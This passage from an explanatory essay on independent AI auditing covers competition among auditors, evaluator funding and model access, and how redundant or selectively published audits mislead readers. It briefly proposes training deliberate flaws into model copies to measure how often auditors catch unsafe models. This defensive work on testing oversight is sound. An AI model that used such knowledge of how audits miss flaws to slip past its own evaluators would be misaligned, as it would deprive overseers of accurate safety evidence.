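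### Whether auditors should compete for clients

People disagree about whether a market of private auditors would make audits better or worse. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed such a market in 2023. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, has promoted a similar one. The AI policy researcher Keller Scholl, a critic of both, describes them in the opinion article *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

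Under these proposals, the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses private bodies to check whether developers meet them. Developers who opt in choose a licensed body and receive some protection from lawsuits. A body that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence. Supporters expect the bodies to compete by finding better ways to measure safety, and Freedman also hopes they would keep technical findings separate from political decisions. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private body could also penalise a developer.

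Scholl expects such bodies to compete on speed and price instead, while doing the least that the standards allow. The main comparison is with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If one agency doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. The government recognized the agencies, but an honest one would have lost business at once, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten its survival.

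Buyers don't necessarily correct this. Someone who buys a building wants it to survive a fire, but Scholl argues that some buyers of AI might see light oversight as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the buyer.

The comparison with rating agencies holds in the most important respect, since in both cases the seller picks and pays whoever judges the product. One difference is that defaults across many loan bundles eventually showed which ratings had been wrong, whereas if an AI auditor wrongly passes a model that could cause a catastrophe, there may be no such evidence until the catastrophe happens. The threat to withdraw a licence after bad outcomes is therefore weakest for the most serious risks, which strengthens Scholl's case. On the other hand, developers today have only a few skilled evaluators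 to choose from, so they can shop around less than the banks could.

California has created recognised verification bodies, but without the protection from lawsuits that both proposals include, so a developer there has less to gain from finding a lenient auditor than under the scheme Scholl criticises. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised the state in November to consider having officials assign evaluations, so supporters and critics of private auditing may be closer on this point than the dispute suggests.

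Scholl argues that assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to avoid this tradeoff, because its auditors couldn't compete for clients but in the second year could still earn more by being more accurate.

Paying auditors for accuracy requires a way to measure it, which is easier with AI models than with factories. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. The equivalent in Gujarat would have been to ask factories to pollute more, which they considered impractical. But a developer could deliberately train a flaw into a copy of its model, and a regulator could see which auditors find it. From enough such trials, the insurer could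 learn how often each auditor passes an unsafe model, a figure it now lacks. Deliberate flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the trials would probably overstate the auditors' accuracy, but they could still help to rank the auditors.

### Who pays the evaluators and who lets them in

Readers can judge how strict today's evaluators are likely to be by looking at what they depend on. METR, the best-documented example, takes no fees from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* says METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. An undated post by its founder, Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* describes a looser rule, under which METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

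As of August, METR's donors had recently committed $71 million, enough for at most about 70 AAL-2 audits at $1 million or more each. Skilled staff and access now look scarcer than money, at least for METR. Newer evaluators without such donors may still need fees from the companies they examine.

Access is harder to replace than money. Losing it could affect METR's research as well as its audits, because several developers also give METR free use of their models for research when it isn't evaluating them, according to Barnes.

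Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they avoid saying as a result. Outsiders can't tell what an evaluator has left out, even if it has published other criticisms.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Much like the central fund in Gujarat, a pool would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with fees, but the developer could still shut out a strict one. A court-ordered system backed the auditors in Gujarat, whereas an AI evaluator usually has only an agreement. A legal right of access, like the one Illinois will give its yearly auditors, would address the risk of being shut out more directly.

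The small number of evaluators also makes it hard to find an independent second auditor. Between January and early November 2026, METR listed six posts about its assessments of Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring, and two about OpenAI's. Anyone who hires METR as the second auditor of Anthropic may be asking it to check its own work. One of METR's regular collaborators could use the same methods and so miss the same problems.

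Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. This would protect independence, but it would also keep some of the field's few qualified people out of work for a while. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. The insurer in the example would have an obvious reason to contribute.

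### How a second audit can mislead

A second audit can raise trust without adding evidence. Suppose Ashdown was lenient, and the second auditor, though well known and strict, only read Ashdown's report and found it clearly argued. Fernley then announces that two auditors have confirmed its claim. On the earlier figures, a reader who assumes the second auditor tested the model independently will be 94% confident in the claim, but the evidence justifies little more than 62%. The second auditor can make this mistake less likely by stating which conclusions rest on its own work, but it can't make Fernley include that statement in its advertising.

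Repeating an audit with a narrow scope can also make a tool seem better tested than it is. The bias audits that New York requires measure only whether a hiring tool selects or scores people of different races and sexes at different rates. *Null Compliance* (2024) therefore calls them disparate impact audits rather than bias audits, the law's term. Ten auditors could confirm such a result without learning anything about how the tool treats older or disabled applicants, and employers could still say the tool had passed ten bias audits.

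Legal requirements can make redundant audits more likely. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. If the law requires two audits, a developer may order two with the same narrow scope. Both auditors would then spend scarce time on claims that already have good evidence, while other claims have none.

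Selective publication does more harm, because it lowers what even a careful reader should believe. Suppose Fernley commissions three strict audits, whose mistakes are independent, and intends to publish only one favourable report. Each auditor passes an unsafe model 10% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three does is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

A safe model will almost certainly get at least one favourable report. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the model is safe and knows about this plan should therefore be only 79% confident after seeing a favourable report, compared with 90% if Fernley had commissioned a single audit. If the reader then learned that the other two reports were unfavourable, their confidence should fall to 10%. If all three were favourable and Fernley published them all, their confidence should be above 99%.

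Developers have lawful ways to keep an audit private. After the Comptroller's report, DLA Piper suggested that employers consider a privileged review of their existing bias audits with outside lawyers, to find and fix gaps before they became liabilities. The firm has an interest in selling such reviews, though they can improve an audit. But if a company runs several reviews and publishes only the last, readers can't tell whether it fixed the problem or repeated the review until a reviewer missed the problem.

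A developer can avoid this suspicion by announcing each audit before it starts, along with the auditor's name, the claims the audit will test and the publication date. It should also list any audit that ends early and say why. The insurer could then compare the reports it has received with the audits Fernley announced, and ask about any missing reports before setting a price.
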